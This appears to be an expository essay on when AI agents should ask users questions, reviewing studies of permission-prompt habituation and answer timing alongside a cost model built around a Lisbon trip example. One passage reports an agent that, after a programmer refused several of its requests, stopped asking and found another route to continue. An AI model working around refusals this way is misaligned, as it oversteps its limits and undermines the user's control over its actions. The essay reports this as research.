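Asking at the right moment is only useful if the person reads the question. Felt and colleagues describe how people at first read a warning and think about it before deciding, but after seeing it often enough, click without reading, guided by a few cues such as the position of the "OK" button. Psychologists call this habituation. Habituation to one warning also spreads to others that look similar, so a harmless prompt can make people less careful about a dangerous one.

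Many programmers who use AI agents don't read permission requests carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 programmers between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, just under half said they read them carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading every request defeated the point of using an agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests.

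These figures are self-reported, and the researchers recruited participants through professional contacts and social media, so the results may not describe programmers in general. They probably understate the problem, since few people like to admit that they approve things unread. Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93 per cent of its permission prompts in practice.

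That number doesn't measure how many people approved without thinking, because people should approve most requests from an agent that mostly asks to run harmless tests. To measure inattention, a developer would have to know how often people approve requests that they would refuse if they read them properly.

The programmers still paid more attention when the stakes were higher. About three quarters said they checked requests to write or delete files, or to gain extra privileges, more carefully, and almost two thirds looked harder at anything unexpected. Most said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. People seem to save their attention for requests that look risky, so a dangerous request could slip through if it looks routine.

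Habituation takes time or many prompts to develop. In Yan's experiment, the people who saw the most prompts also blocked the most overreach, the opposite of the effect expected from fatigue. Eighteen prompts in a few minutes may be too few to cause it. Participants in the 2018 phone study, who saw up to four prompts a day, denied 20 per cent of requests in the first part of the week and 26 per cent in the second. Only three of the 37 said the prompts annoyed them.

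Felt and colleagues responded to habituation by trying to reduce the number of prompts. They proposed that a phone should grant a permission automatically if the owner can easily undo the result, or if the worst outcome is a nuisance, such as too much vibration. If the owner starts the action herself, her normal steps can also serve as permission. For example, choosing three photos to send gives the app access to only those three. A separate prompt should appear only when neither method will work, and a prompt at installation only when the app must act without her. Of the 83 kinds of permission they sorted this way, the phone could grant 55 per cent automatically and build 23 per cent into the owner's normal steps. Another 16 per cent needed prompts during use, and 6 per cent needed prompts at installation.

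The same approach would suit the assistant. It can add the flight times to the user's calendar without asking, because she can easily delete them. When she picks the 11:30 from a list of fares, her choice can also authorise it to send the airline the family's names. The assistant should ask only before steps like paying for a ticket that she can't cancel. Yan suggests another option for reversible actions, which is to show a short countdown and go ahead unless the user stops it.

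### Permission and preference

When the assistant asks "Shall I pay £910 for the 11:30?" and the user taps "yes", her answer allows the payment and suggests that avoiding the dawn flight is worth at least £270 to her. If she tapped without reading, she may be able to cancel the ticket, but the assistant will still have learned something false about θ and may choose expensive flights for her next trip too.

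Salerno and colleagues warn about this problem in systems that learn from past approvals. Repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so a system shouldn't assume that the person wants the same decision every time. Yan suggests that when a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the agent could propose a rule allowing them for the user to confirm. That is safer than inferring the rule silently, but she may approve the rule without reading it too. The assistant could get a more reliable answer by showing both flights and letting her pick one, because she couldn't just tap "yes" out of habit.

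Permission and preference can also differ. The user might want the 11:30 flight and still refuse to let the assistant store her card number. She might let it spend up to £1,000 but hope that it spends £640. Yan makes the same distinction with the ride to the airport. The participants' task required the ride, but some of them still wanted to approve it themselves.

The main difference is that a permission also protects people from harm, whether the agent is mistaken, badly designed or working for someone else. Wijesekera and colleagues consider it worse for a phone to share data its owner wanted to keep private than to withhold data she would have shared, because she can't take it back once an app has sent it elsewhere. An assistant that is unsure whether it may read her bank statements should therefore not read them, while one that is unsure whether she prefers an aisle seat can pick one.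 For the same reason, an early "never" may deserve more respect when it is about private messages than when it is about flights that land after midnight, even if she would say yes to both when the choice came up.

Even a clear refusal can be ambiguous. One programmer Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and found another way to continue. The programmer couldn't tell whether the new approach still respected the refusals. If the Lisbon user says the assistant can't search her messages for the passport numbers, she may mean only that her messages are private, and the assistant could look in her photos instead. Or she may want to type the numbers in herself. The assistant should ask which she means before it looks anywhere else.

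For preferences, the most useful lesson from these studies may be that people rarely commit themselves in advance. In Yan's experiment, 31 of the 35 people who wrote rules chose "ask me first" for spending money. The Lisbon user may well do the same if the assistant asks her at breakfast whether it can pay for things on its own. A narrower question, such as whether it may spend up to £950 on direct flights for these dates, would be easier to answer with a firm yes, although Yan didn't test rules that specific. If she still says "ask me", the assistant will have to stop when it finds a good fare during her meeting.

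## What waiting for an answer costs the assistant

At noon the assistant has found two good flights, but the Lisbon user is in a meeting until two. It can wait, but the fares may go up. Or it can guess that she wants the 11:30 and book an airport transfer, a car-hire slot and a table for the first evening around that flight. If she then asks for the 6:10, it has to redo most of those bookings. Rework is the work an assistant must redo, or the time it must wait, because an answer came late. An answer at breakfast would have avoided it, and avoiding rework is the clearest advantage of asking early.

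### How a guess limits later repairs

Gulati and colleagues describe the problem as commitment. Each action the assistant takes on a guess is one that a later answer may come too late to change. They write C_d(t) for the share of the actions taken by time t that depend on the missing information, where d is the kind of information. If the assistant has taken ten actions and four of them assumed the 11:30 flight, C is 0.4. They then propose a limit on what an answer can be worth:

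VOI_d(t) ≤ VOI_d(0) × (1 − C_d(t))

The value of information (VOI) is how much the answer improves the assistant's chance of success. If an answer at the start would have raised that chance by 40 percentage points, an answer after those ten actions can raise it by at most 24. The gain may be smaller, because fitting new information into half-finished work takes effort and can introduce mistakes.

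The formula works better as a rough illustration than as an exact rule. It assumes that nobody can undo a committed action, but the assistant can usually cancel a restaurant booking for free. Also, if the first action depends on the missing answer, then after one step all of the actions so far depend on it, so C is 1 and, by the formula, an answer that arrives then is worthless. But in the experiments below, such an answer can be worth nearly as much as full instructions. Counting the dependent actions as a share of the whole job would fit the argument better.

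Some kinds of missing information should do more harm than others. Gulati and colleagues use four kinds, which they take from *LHAW*:

| Missing information | On the Lisbon trip | What they expected delay to do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Whether to book the trip or only draw up a shortlist | Destroy most of the answer's value early, because nearly every action depends on it |
| Context | Whether "the family" includes the grandparents | The same |
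| Input | Where the passport numbers are | Reduce the value gradually, because the assistant can find some things by looking |
| Constraint | The £2,300 limit on spending | Let the assistant break the rule before it hears of it, so that a late correction disrupts finished work |

### Inserting the answer at five points

Gulati and colleagues tested these predictions on 84 tasks from *LHAW*, each with one or more details removed. The tasks came from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas has short jobs that use software tools and take 6 to 20 actions. TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code, some taking more than 100 actions.

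The researchers ran each task under seven conditions. In one, the agent had full instructions, and in another it never received the missing detail. In the other five, the user sent the detail in a message, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format", at a set point between 10 and 90 per cent of the length of a fully informed run. The agents couldn't ask questions. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) tried every task three times under each condition, and DeepSeek V3.2 did the same on MCP-Atlas only, for a total of 6,048 runs.

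The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of the three tries succeeded. A case is one model working on one task.

| Benchmark and missing detail | No answer | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
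| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On MCP-Atlas (first row), an agent that learned its goal 10 per cent of the way through a job did almost as well as one that knew it from the start, and an agent that learned it at 70 per cent did no better than one that never learned it. These jobs are so short that 10 per cent nearly always means after the first action. One task asked for data in a format suitable for spreadsheets, and without more detail the models chose JSON, a format meant for programs. When the request for CSV, the usual spreadsheet format, came halfway through, two of the three models had to throw away three to five actions. When it came at 90 per cent, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

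Gulati and colleagues also conclude that answers about inputs keep their value until about halfway. The MCP-Atlas figures support this poorly. Full instructions added 0.24 there (0.57 against 0.33). An answer about inputs at 10 per cent recovered about half of that, but one at 30 or 50 per cent recovered only an eighth. An answer about goals at 30 per cent still recovered a quarter of what full instructions added. The curve for inputs looks gentler mainly because there was less to lose. SWE-Bench Pro fits the conclusion better, with a slow decline from 1.00 to 0.75.

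The researchers' own table contradicts the stronger claim in their abstract, that putting off any kind of answer past the middle of the run leaves the agent worse off than never asking. On SWE-Bench Pro, late answers about goals, inputs and constraints all scored well above no answer. On MCP-Atlas, late goal answers scored 0.01 below no answer, a negligible difference. The strongest evidence of harm is that input answers given at 90 per cent of the run on MCP-Atlas scored 0.25, against 0.33 with no answer, but with 28 cases that is a gap of about two cases. The researchers' statistical tests looked only for improvement over no answer, so they can't show harm. The researchers found a reliable improvement only for answers that came by 30 per cent of the run, and only for goals and constraints in tasks that agents always failed without the missing detail.

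The SWE-Bench Pro results aren't a clear rebuttal either. A fully informed agent needed only one action for some of the tasks, so on those tasks all five inserted answers arrived at the same moment. The "90 per cent" column therefore includes answers that weren't late, which makes late answers look better than they were.

All of these figures are rough. The fall from 0.78 to 0.50 in the first row, for example, is from 14 cases out of 18 to nine. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that received input details at 10 per cent did better than agents that had them from the start. This is probably chance, although a separate message may also be easier to notice than a detail in a long prompt. On TheAgentCompany, agents succeeded so rarely even with full instructions (0.20 for goals and 0.29 for inputs) that any effect of timing was hard to see. Gulati and colleagues work at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers.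 Newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

They argue that the timing effects depend on the task rather than the model, because different models' results on the same tasks correlated, strongly on TheAgentCompany and more weakly overall. But the results they correlated were success rates, which would correlate across models anyway if some tasks are harder than others, regardless of when the answer comes.

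Gulati and colleagues' measure of wasted work is easier to interpret. It counts the actions an agent took before the answer arrived that didn't appear in the fully informed run. On TheAgentCompany, no actions were wasted when the answer arrived 10 per cent of the way through, because office jobs start with steps like opening a browser, which are useful whatever the answer is. The wasted share rose steadily to 22 per cent when the answer arrived at 90 per cent. On SWE-Bench Pro, the number of wasted actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4. On MCP-Atlas, the wasted share was already 38 per cent after an early answer and reached 53 per cent after a late one. They treat these figures as upper limits, since an agent that looks through the wrong tables may learn where the right one is.

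### The inserted answers were always correct

The inserted messages were always true, so the curves measure how much correct information helps at each point, but not whether a person could have supplied it that early.

For most of the details in these benchmarks, people can answer as well before the work starts as they can later. They already know whether they want a spreadsheet and which folder holds the budget. The Lisbon user also knows at the start whether she wants a booking or a shortlist, and which week she means. Those questions cause the most rework when the assistant asks them late. Her early answer about how much a later start is worth to her is more doubtful, because she may need to see some flights before she has a view.

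The assistant can also work for a while without committing to an answer to that second question. It runs the same search however much she would pay to avoid a dawn departure, just as Shah's robot makes the same crust for every pie. Only the transfer, the car and the first dinner depend on the flight. If the assistant searches first and makes those bookings last, it can ask at noon without redoing anything.

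An assistant that asks a question during a task still has to wait for the user to reply. In the experiment, the user's messages took no time because they appeared between two actions. *LHAW* names three drawbacks of asking a real person, but doesn't quantify them: the interruption, the delay while the work stops, and the trust that an assistant loses by asking too much. If the user is in a meeting when the question comes up, the delay may be worse than having to redo the work, especially if the cheaper fare sells out in the meantime.

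An early answer can also do harm by hiding the fact that a detail is missing. *LHAW* removed details from instructions, sometimes by deleting them and sometimes by replacing them with vague phrases such as "the file" or "an appropriate color". The vague versions could be harder because they often led agents to make confident, wrong assumptions, while a deletion gave agents a chance to notice that something was missing. "Comfort" is similarly vague. An assistant with "comfort" on file might not stop to ask about flight times, as it might if it had no answer at all.

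### How often agents ask, and when

Early answers save work only if the agent asks early, and in tests agents often didn't. Gulati and colleagues gave three models a way to question a simulated user and ran 100 sessions with each on tasks from TheAgentCompany that were missing some information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 sessions, at about the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The prompt told all three that critical information might be missing and that they should ask for it, so they might have asked less without the hint.

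The researchers compare these times with their curves and conclude that the models ask about goals too late. However, they took the questions from the only benchmark on which answers about goals made no measurable difference at any time. They also describe GPT-5.2 as over-asking, which seems inconsistent with its asking in only half of the sessions where it lacked something. GPT-5.2 succeeded less often than Claude (in 3 per cent of sessions, compared with 11), so its extra questions may not have been good.

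*LHAW* tested agents on 285 tasks with incomplete instructions, with and without a tool for asking questions. It adapted these from tasks that agents could complete, or at least get well into, with full instructions. The table shows how often the same three models asked, and how often they succeeded at least once in three tries.

| Benchmark and model | Tries in which it asked | Success without asking | Success when able to ask |
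|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

On MCP-Atlas, Claude asked about half as many questions as GPT-5.2 and gained as much from asking. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude and Gemini asked very few questions and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 rose from the lowest score of the three to the highest.

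The number of questions also depended on what the agent believed about its user. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas, a sentence or two added to the prompt described the user either as a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, or as someone sitting beside the agent waiting to help. Claude asked the executive 124 questions, the user in the ordinary prompt 186 and the patient user 266. It completed 56, 63 and 65 per cent of the tasks' checkpoints respectively. Most of the benefit came from the questions Claude thought worth asking a busy person, and the 80 questions it asked the patient user beyond the ordinary 186 added about two points.

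*LHAW* also used a language model to look for faults in the agents' questions. For each agent model, it flagged poor timing in at most 4 per cent of the tries where that model asked something. It flagged poor quality far more often, usually because an agent had packed several questions into one.

In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Underspecificity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to shorten 500 real reports of software problems, leaving out much of the detail, and gave them to coding agents built on older models. GPT-4o also played the user, with access to the full report. The agents mostly carried on without asking questions unless the prompt required them to. When they had to ask, every model solved significantly more problems than it did without asking, with gains of up to 74 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of the success rate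 it had with full reports, and Llama 3.1 reached 54 per cent.

Some of that gain may come because the simulated user could tell the agent which files to change, which many people who report a bug couldn't do. In the silent runs, Claude Sonnet 4 made up for the missing details by exploring and trying more solutions. This raised the cost so much that the researchers tested it on only 100 of the 500 problems.

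One remedy is to have one agent look for missing information while another writes the code, as Edwards and Schuster did in *Ask or Assume?* (2026). With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4 per cent of coding tasks with incomplete instructions, against 61.2 per cent for a single agent that could also ask questions. The pair's result was close to the 70.4 per cent reported for full instructions in *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a practitioner's blog post about a later version of the paper.

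According to the same post, the pair asked 42 per cent of their questions early in the run and 43 per cent in the middle. The single agent asked 44 per cent of its questions late, when it had probably settled on an approach. The post advises programmers to make their agents clarify before coding, "not during". That doesn't follow from these figures, because the more successful system asked more than half of its questions after the early stage. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the pair solved the same share of tasks but asked more than three times as many questions.

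Some questions are worth asking partway through a task because the assistant can't foresee them at the start. The tasks in *HiL Bench*, for example, contain gaps and contradictions that an agent can discover only by exploring. Similarly, the assistant couldn't have asked at breakfast whether the user minded the night flight landing at 1:40, because it hadn't found the flight yet. When the leading models tested on *HiL Bench* had to decide for themselves whether to ask, none recovered more than a fraction of its performance with full information.

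Newer models still seem to need help deciding which questions to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) studies coding agents built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and other models. Its method collects many possible questions, filters out those that wouldn't matter, and keeps at most five. It was better at asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones than the approach in *Ask or Assume?*, which leaves decisions about asking to the model and, according to *CONTRA*, often misses necessary questions.

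### Guesses that no answer can repair

Redoing work is less serious than taking an action that can't be reversed. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests agents on maintaining live computer systems, with instructions that leave out details such as which system to act on. Each of its 69 task families is based on real incidents and keeps the safe action the same while the instructions grow vaguer. When the target was unclear, agents often acted on the wrong one. Clues about how much damage a mistake would do only weakly affected their behaviour.

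An agent that restarts the wrong server cuts off the people using it before anyone can correct the mistake. On the trip, a wrong guess about the transfer wastes a few minutes of the assistant's time. But if the assistant guesses wrong about which of two Lisbon hotels with the same name the user meant, and makes a payment the hotel won't refund, she loses the price of the room.

### Answers that arrive in pieces

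An assistant that asks each question when the choice comes up receives its instructions bit by bit, which may also make it perform worse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 simulation of more than 200,000 conversations with 15 language models. The models performed 39 per cent worse on average when their instructions came over several turns than when they came all at once. None of them used tools or built anything, so the loss can't have come from having to undo finished work. They seem to have settled on an interpretation early and stuck to it.

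That result may not carry over to agents that act in the world. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents during 165 tasks on websites, such as shopping or finding a route. In their main experiments, the user's message supplied a missing detail, corrected a mistake or dropped a requirement. Claude Opus 4.5 did better when the message came later. It succeeded in 47 per cent of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57 per cent when it came four fifths of the way through, compared with 14 per cent without the message. They think a strong model can keep its progress and repair only the part that the message affects.

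They also report that weaker models did worse the later the message came, but part of the evidence is unreliable. For three of the four positions, their table gives Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 identical results on every type of website, which looks like a copying error.

In one of their examples, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university in Pittsburgh when the user told it to start from a different place. In the run where the repair failed, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the map's search form and reported the wrong times. If the user told the Lisbon assistant at noon that her sister was coming too, it could make the same mistake by updating its notes but leaving four passengers in the airline's form.

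Engineers are trying to make such repairs more efficient. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026), a paper on the servers that run language models, treats a user's correction as a switch to a new version of the work, which keeps only the parts of the old one that are still valid. This could reduce the computation an agent wastes after a late answer, though it can't bring back a fare that has sold out.

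*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a simpler method. Once the agent has received several answers, it should write one new set of instructions and start again from that. The instructions should list both what the user has decided and what is still open, because a summary can turn an ambiguous remark into a firm requirement. If the Lisbon assistant starts again after lunch with "the user wants comfort" in its instructions, it may book a £910 flight because of a word she used before she saw any fares.

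## Choosing when to ask

The Lisbon user would like to fly direct, but the direct flights may sell out. The assistant would then have to choose between a connection with a one-hour change in Madrid and one with a four-hour change. It can ask her at breakfast which she would prefer, or wait and ask only if the direct flights sell out. At breakfast she may answer carelessly, because she will probably never take either connection. If the assistant waits, it may have to interrupt her meeting and then redo transfer and hotel arrangements that it based on a guess.

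### Early, late or both

We can compare these plans with a small model by measuring everything in pounds, counting the user's trouble as the amount she would pay to avoid it.

- V is how much better off she is with the right connection than with the wrong one.
- q is the probability that the choice arises at all.
- pE is the probability that an early answer is right, and pL is the probability that a late one is.
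- b is the trouble of answering one more question at breakfast.
- c is the trouble of an interruption later.
- w is the rework that a late answer causes.

If the assistant asks early, the user answers the question whether or not the choice ever arises:

value of asking early = q·pE·V − b

If it asks late, nobody pays anything unless the choice arises:

value of asking late = q(pL·V − c − w)

So asking late is better when

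q(pL − pE)V + b > q(c + w)

The left side contains the benefits of waiting, which are a more accurate answer and one fewer question at breakfast. The right side contains the interruption and the rework. Dividing both sides by q turns b into b/q, which grows as the choice becomes less likely. If the user values the trouble of answering at 20p and the choice has a one in twenty chance of arising, the assistant causes £4 of trouble, on average, for each early answer it uses.

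The assistant could also do both. It asks at breakfast, plans around that provisional answer, and checks with her if the choice arises. She answers two questions, but the assistant redoes work only if the answers differ, which happens with probability d:

value of asking twice = q(pL·V − c − d·w) − b

Take some invented figures. Let V be £10, q 0.3, pE 0.7, pL 0.9, b 20p and c £1. If mistakes in the early answer have nothing to do with mistakes in the late one, the two differ whenever exactly one is wrong, so d is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. The best plan then depends on the rework:

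| Rework caused by a late answer | Ask early | Ask late | Ask twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0.50 | £1.90 | £2.25 | £2.15 |
| £2 | £1.90 | £1.80 | £2.00 |
| £4 | £1.90 | £1.20 | £1.79 |

With these figures, the assistant should wait if rework costs less than about £1, ask twice if it costs between £1 and £2.94, and rely on the breakfast answer if it costs more. An assistant that never asked and guessed right half the time would score £1.50, so asking late is worse than not asking when rework costs £4.

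The mistakes may well be related, though. If everyone who answers wrongly at noon also answered wrongly at breakfast, the two answers differ only 20 per cent of the time. Asking twice is then worth £1.96, slightly more than asking early, even if rework costs £4.

The assistant can decide at noon, rather than at breakfast, whether to ask again. By then the user has answered once, and the assistant knows how much work a change of mind would undo. Checking raises the chance of a right answer from 0.7 to 0.9, which is worth £2, and it costs £1 plus 34 per cent of the cost of the rework. The assistant should check if the rework would cost less than £2.94 and otherwise go by her first answer.

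### How often people pick the better option

A fixed pE and pL are crude, because people make more mistakes when the options are close. Researchers who build assistants often use a formula for noisy choice:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·ΔU))

P is the probability that someone picks the better option for her, ΔU is how much better it is, and β measures how reliably her answers follow that difference. She answers at random if β is 0 and almost always picks the better option if β is very large. In the example, ΔU equals V, so a pE of 0.7 means a β of about 0.085, and a pL of 0.9 means about 0.22.

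Using a lower β for the question "price or comfort?" than for a choice between two fares on a screen is an inference, though it fits the research on examples. The nearest support comes from work on other kinds of feedback. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) favours estimating β for each type of feedback, such as demonstrations and comparisons, over using a default value. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), a tool for collecting feedback, is based on the idea that β may also vary with the task, the person and the stage of training. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2023) use one β for a person thinking of an action unaided and another for the same person deciding whether to accept a suggestion, because accepting or refusing is easier.

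*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* also finds that overestimating β is particularly harmful. This could happen in the Lisbon example if the assistant believed that the breakfast answer was 90 per cent reliable when it was only 70 per cent reliable. It would calculate that a second answer of the same reliability could at most cancel out the first, so it would expect to gain nothing by checking. It would then skip a question that is worth £2 and costs little more than £1. An assistant that underestimates β asks too often.

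The formula also changes which choices are worth asking about late. The table uses the same two values of β and varies only the stakes. Its last column shows how much the late answer improves the outcome when the choice arises, before subtracting the effects of interruption and rework.

| V | Right when asked early | Right when asked late | Gain from the late answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2 | 54% | 61% | £0.13 |
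| £10 | 70% | 90% | £2.00 |
| £20 | 84% | 99% | £2.86 |
| £40 | 97% | nearly 100% | £1.30 |

On these figures, asking at the moment of choice helps most with moderately important choices. A mistake hardly matters when the options differ by £2, and people rarely make one when they differ by £40, even when asked in advance.

That last conclusion is doubtful because the formula assumes that people know their options and judge them with only slight inconsistency, which makes large mistakes rare. But a user can easily make a large mistake if she doesn't know that the cheap flight lands at 1:40, or if she says "comfort" when she means legroom. An assistant shouldn't rely on the formula to justify settling important matters in general terms.

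### Whether the question is worth asking

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for leaving out questions that aren't worth asking at any time. The assistant lists the things its user might want, with a probability for each, and finds the action that is best on average. Then, for each question it could ask, it goes through the possible answers, updating the probabilities and finding the best action again. The value of the question is how much better the new best action is than the original one, averaged over the possible answers. If the most valuable question is worth more than the trouble of answering it, the assistant asks it and repeats the calculation. Otherwise, it acts.

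Suppose the assistant thinks that avoiding the dawn flight is equally likely to be worth £100 or £400 to the user, and that the later flight costs £270 more. Without asking, it would book the dawn flight, because avoiding it is worth only £250 on average. If it asks and she says £400, it books the later flight and leaves her £130 better off. That happens half the time, so asking is worth £65 on average. If the later flight cost only £20 more, the assistant would be just as unsure of her answer, but it would book the later flight either way, so asking would gain her nothing.

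A common alternative is for an assistant to ask whenever its confidence falls below a set level. The main weakness of this approach is that the assistant would ask in both cases. A reward for reducing uncertainty could have the same fault if it ignored what the answer is for. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* trains agents to ask questions that help identify the user's goal and make the agents' later tool use more reliable. It reports more successful tasks with very few extra exchanges.

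Dong and colleagues tested their rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, flight choices and online shopping. In the flight task, the model saw which flights a person had picked in five earlier rounds, could ask questions, and then had to predict which of three new flights they would prefer. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. This was a demanding comparison, because the researchers tuned the alternatives separately for each penalty for asking, while their own rule needed no tuning.

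It did worse when questions were expensive. In one set of games, where the model had to guess an animal or diagnose an illness, Gemini scored as follows:

| Cost per question | Dong and colleagues' rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never ask) |

When questions carried the highest penalty, the model kept asking them even though it would have done better to ask none. It probably overestimated the value of the answers. The rule relies on the model's own probabilities, and Dong and colleagues found that these matched its accuracy less well for illnesses than for animals. An assistant that overestimates how useful its questions are will keep interrupting a busy person.

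The rule compares asking now with acting now, but not with asking later. This matters most for choices that may never arise. Suppose the assistant has twenty questions like the one about Madrid. Each is about a choice that has a 15 per cent chance of arising and would need 50p of rework if the assistant asked late. At breakfast, asking each question is worth 10p more than guessing, after subtracting the trouble of answering it. Under the rule, the assistant would ask all twenty, for a total gain of £2, or about £4.50 if it also checked the answers when choices arose. Waiting and asking only about the three or so choices that arise would gain £7.50.

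Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, applied a similar calculation to robots that ask while they work. When the value of a question passes a threshold, the robot shows a person two possible actions and asks which is better. In simulations, including one of driving, it performed better and asked fewer questions than robots that asked at random or whenever they were unsure. Their calculation also assumes that the robot will never ask again, which overstates the value of asking now. This is partly offset by a second assumption, that the robot will know the goal when it takes its later actions. They think the two errors may roughly cancel, and the method worked well in their tests. But their robot was already moving when it asked, while an assistant at breakfast has all its work ahead of it and many more chances to ask later.

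### Mistakes that asking again won't fix

In the noisy-choice formula, the user has a fixed preference and sometimes misreports it at random. Asking again helps with that kind of mistake. If each answer is right 70 per cent of the time and the mistakes are independent, the majority of three answers is right 78 per cent of the time, and the majority of five 84 per cent. But if a rested user in March underestimates how tired she will be at half past three in August, she can give the same wrong answer five times. A lower β doesn't describe her well, because it implies more random answers and hers are consistent.

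Asking twice is also less useful when both answers tend to contain the same mistakes. If the user repeats her breakfast answer at noon because she feels bound by it, the assistant learns nothing from the agreement. With the earlier figures, asking twice is then worth only £1.60, less than asking once at breakfast. To get an independent check, the assistant should show her the connections at noon without first mentioning her earlier answer. If her choice differs from that answer, the assistant can point this out and ask which to follow.

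Asking the question may also change ΔU itself. Before breakfast, the user may have had no opinion about changing planes in Madrid. When the assistant mentions a four-hour change, she realises that the children could have a proper lunch there, and the longer connection becomes more attractive. The model treats V as fixed before anyone asks, so it does not account for this change. An assistant that only maximised these sums could score higher by making its user care a great deal about something it was sure to get right.

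An early question can also improve later answers. If thinking about real connections at breakfast helped the user judge them at noon, raising pL from 0.9 to 0.95, the improvement would be worth 15p, most of the 20p that the question costs.

The model also depends on the standard for a right answer. If that is her satisfaction in September, pL could be lower than pE.

De Peuter and Kaski tried to handle consistent mistakes by having an assistant learn a person's biases as well as her goals. They simulated travellers planning a day out from a list of 100 sights, each with a location, admission price and topics. The travellers differed in their interests and in how much they minded paying. About half also had an anchoring bias, and would not consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. The assistant suggested changes, observed how the traveller responded, and updated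 its estimates of her interests and her bias. An assistant that did not account for the bias might infer from a refused museum that she disliked museums, when the museum was just too far from her route.

The researchers compared this assistant with several others. One asked the traveller to compare pairs of complete day trips at the start, then planned the whole day alone. After 18 or more exchanges, travellers who received suggestions had better days than those with any other assistant. With fewer exchanges they did not, partly because an assistant that only makes suggestions needs several exchanges to fill a day. A version that could also change the plan itself did better than the others after eight exchanges. Assistants that assumed every traveller was biased, or that none was, did worse than the one that inferred whether each traveller was biased.

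De Peuter and Kaski attribute their assistant's better results more to the travellers' freedom to ignore bad suggestions than to its knowledge of their interests, which was only slightly more accurate. An assistant that acted alone on a mistaken belief spoiled the plan. This favours leaving the final decision to the user whenever she is available, apart from any concern about the accuracy of her answers.

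The travellers were simulated, and the assistant knew in advance what form a bias could take. Real users have biases that nobody has listed. De Peuter and Kaski also cite Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's result that behaviour alone doesn't always reveal which part of it comes from a person's goals and which from her biases. If the Lisbon user turns down three hotels across the river, she may dislike the area, or she may think it is further away than it is. Offering her a fourth hotel there won't show which is true. The assistant could tell her that the ferry takes ten minutes and see whether she reconsiders.

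### A rule for each kind of question

No assistant will have exact figures for these quantities, but it can often tell which of them is large. That is enough for a rough rule:

| Kind of question | What matters most | When to ask | On the Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall goals and budgets | The choice is certain to arise, and a late answer undoes a lot of work | At the start | Should I book, or only make a shortlist? |
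| Matters of taste | People answer better with the options in view | When the options are there, before booking anything that depends on them | The 6:10 or the 11:30? |
| Familiar choices | Early and late answers are equally good | At the start if the choice is likely, otherwise when it arises | How many suitcases? |
| Temptations | The late answer may be the worse one | At the start, asking also whether to hold her to it | May I book a flight that lands after midnight? |
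| Irreversible steps | One mistake costs far more than a question | Just before the step, whatever she said earlier | Shall I pay £910 for a ticket you can't cancel? |

For overall goals, q is 1 and pE is about equal to pL, so asking early is better whenever answering the question is less of a burden than an interruption and the rework combined, which is nearly always the case. This fits the curves that Gulati and colleagues measured on short tasks, where an answer about the goal lost most of its value after the first few actions. The total budget is one of these goals, but the question of how to divide it between flights and hotel is better left until later, because the user can judge that better with complete trips in front of her.

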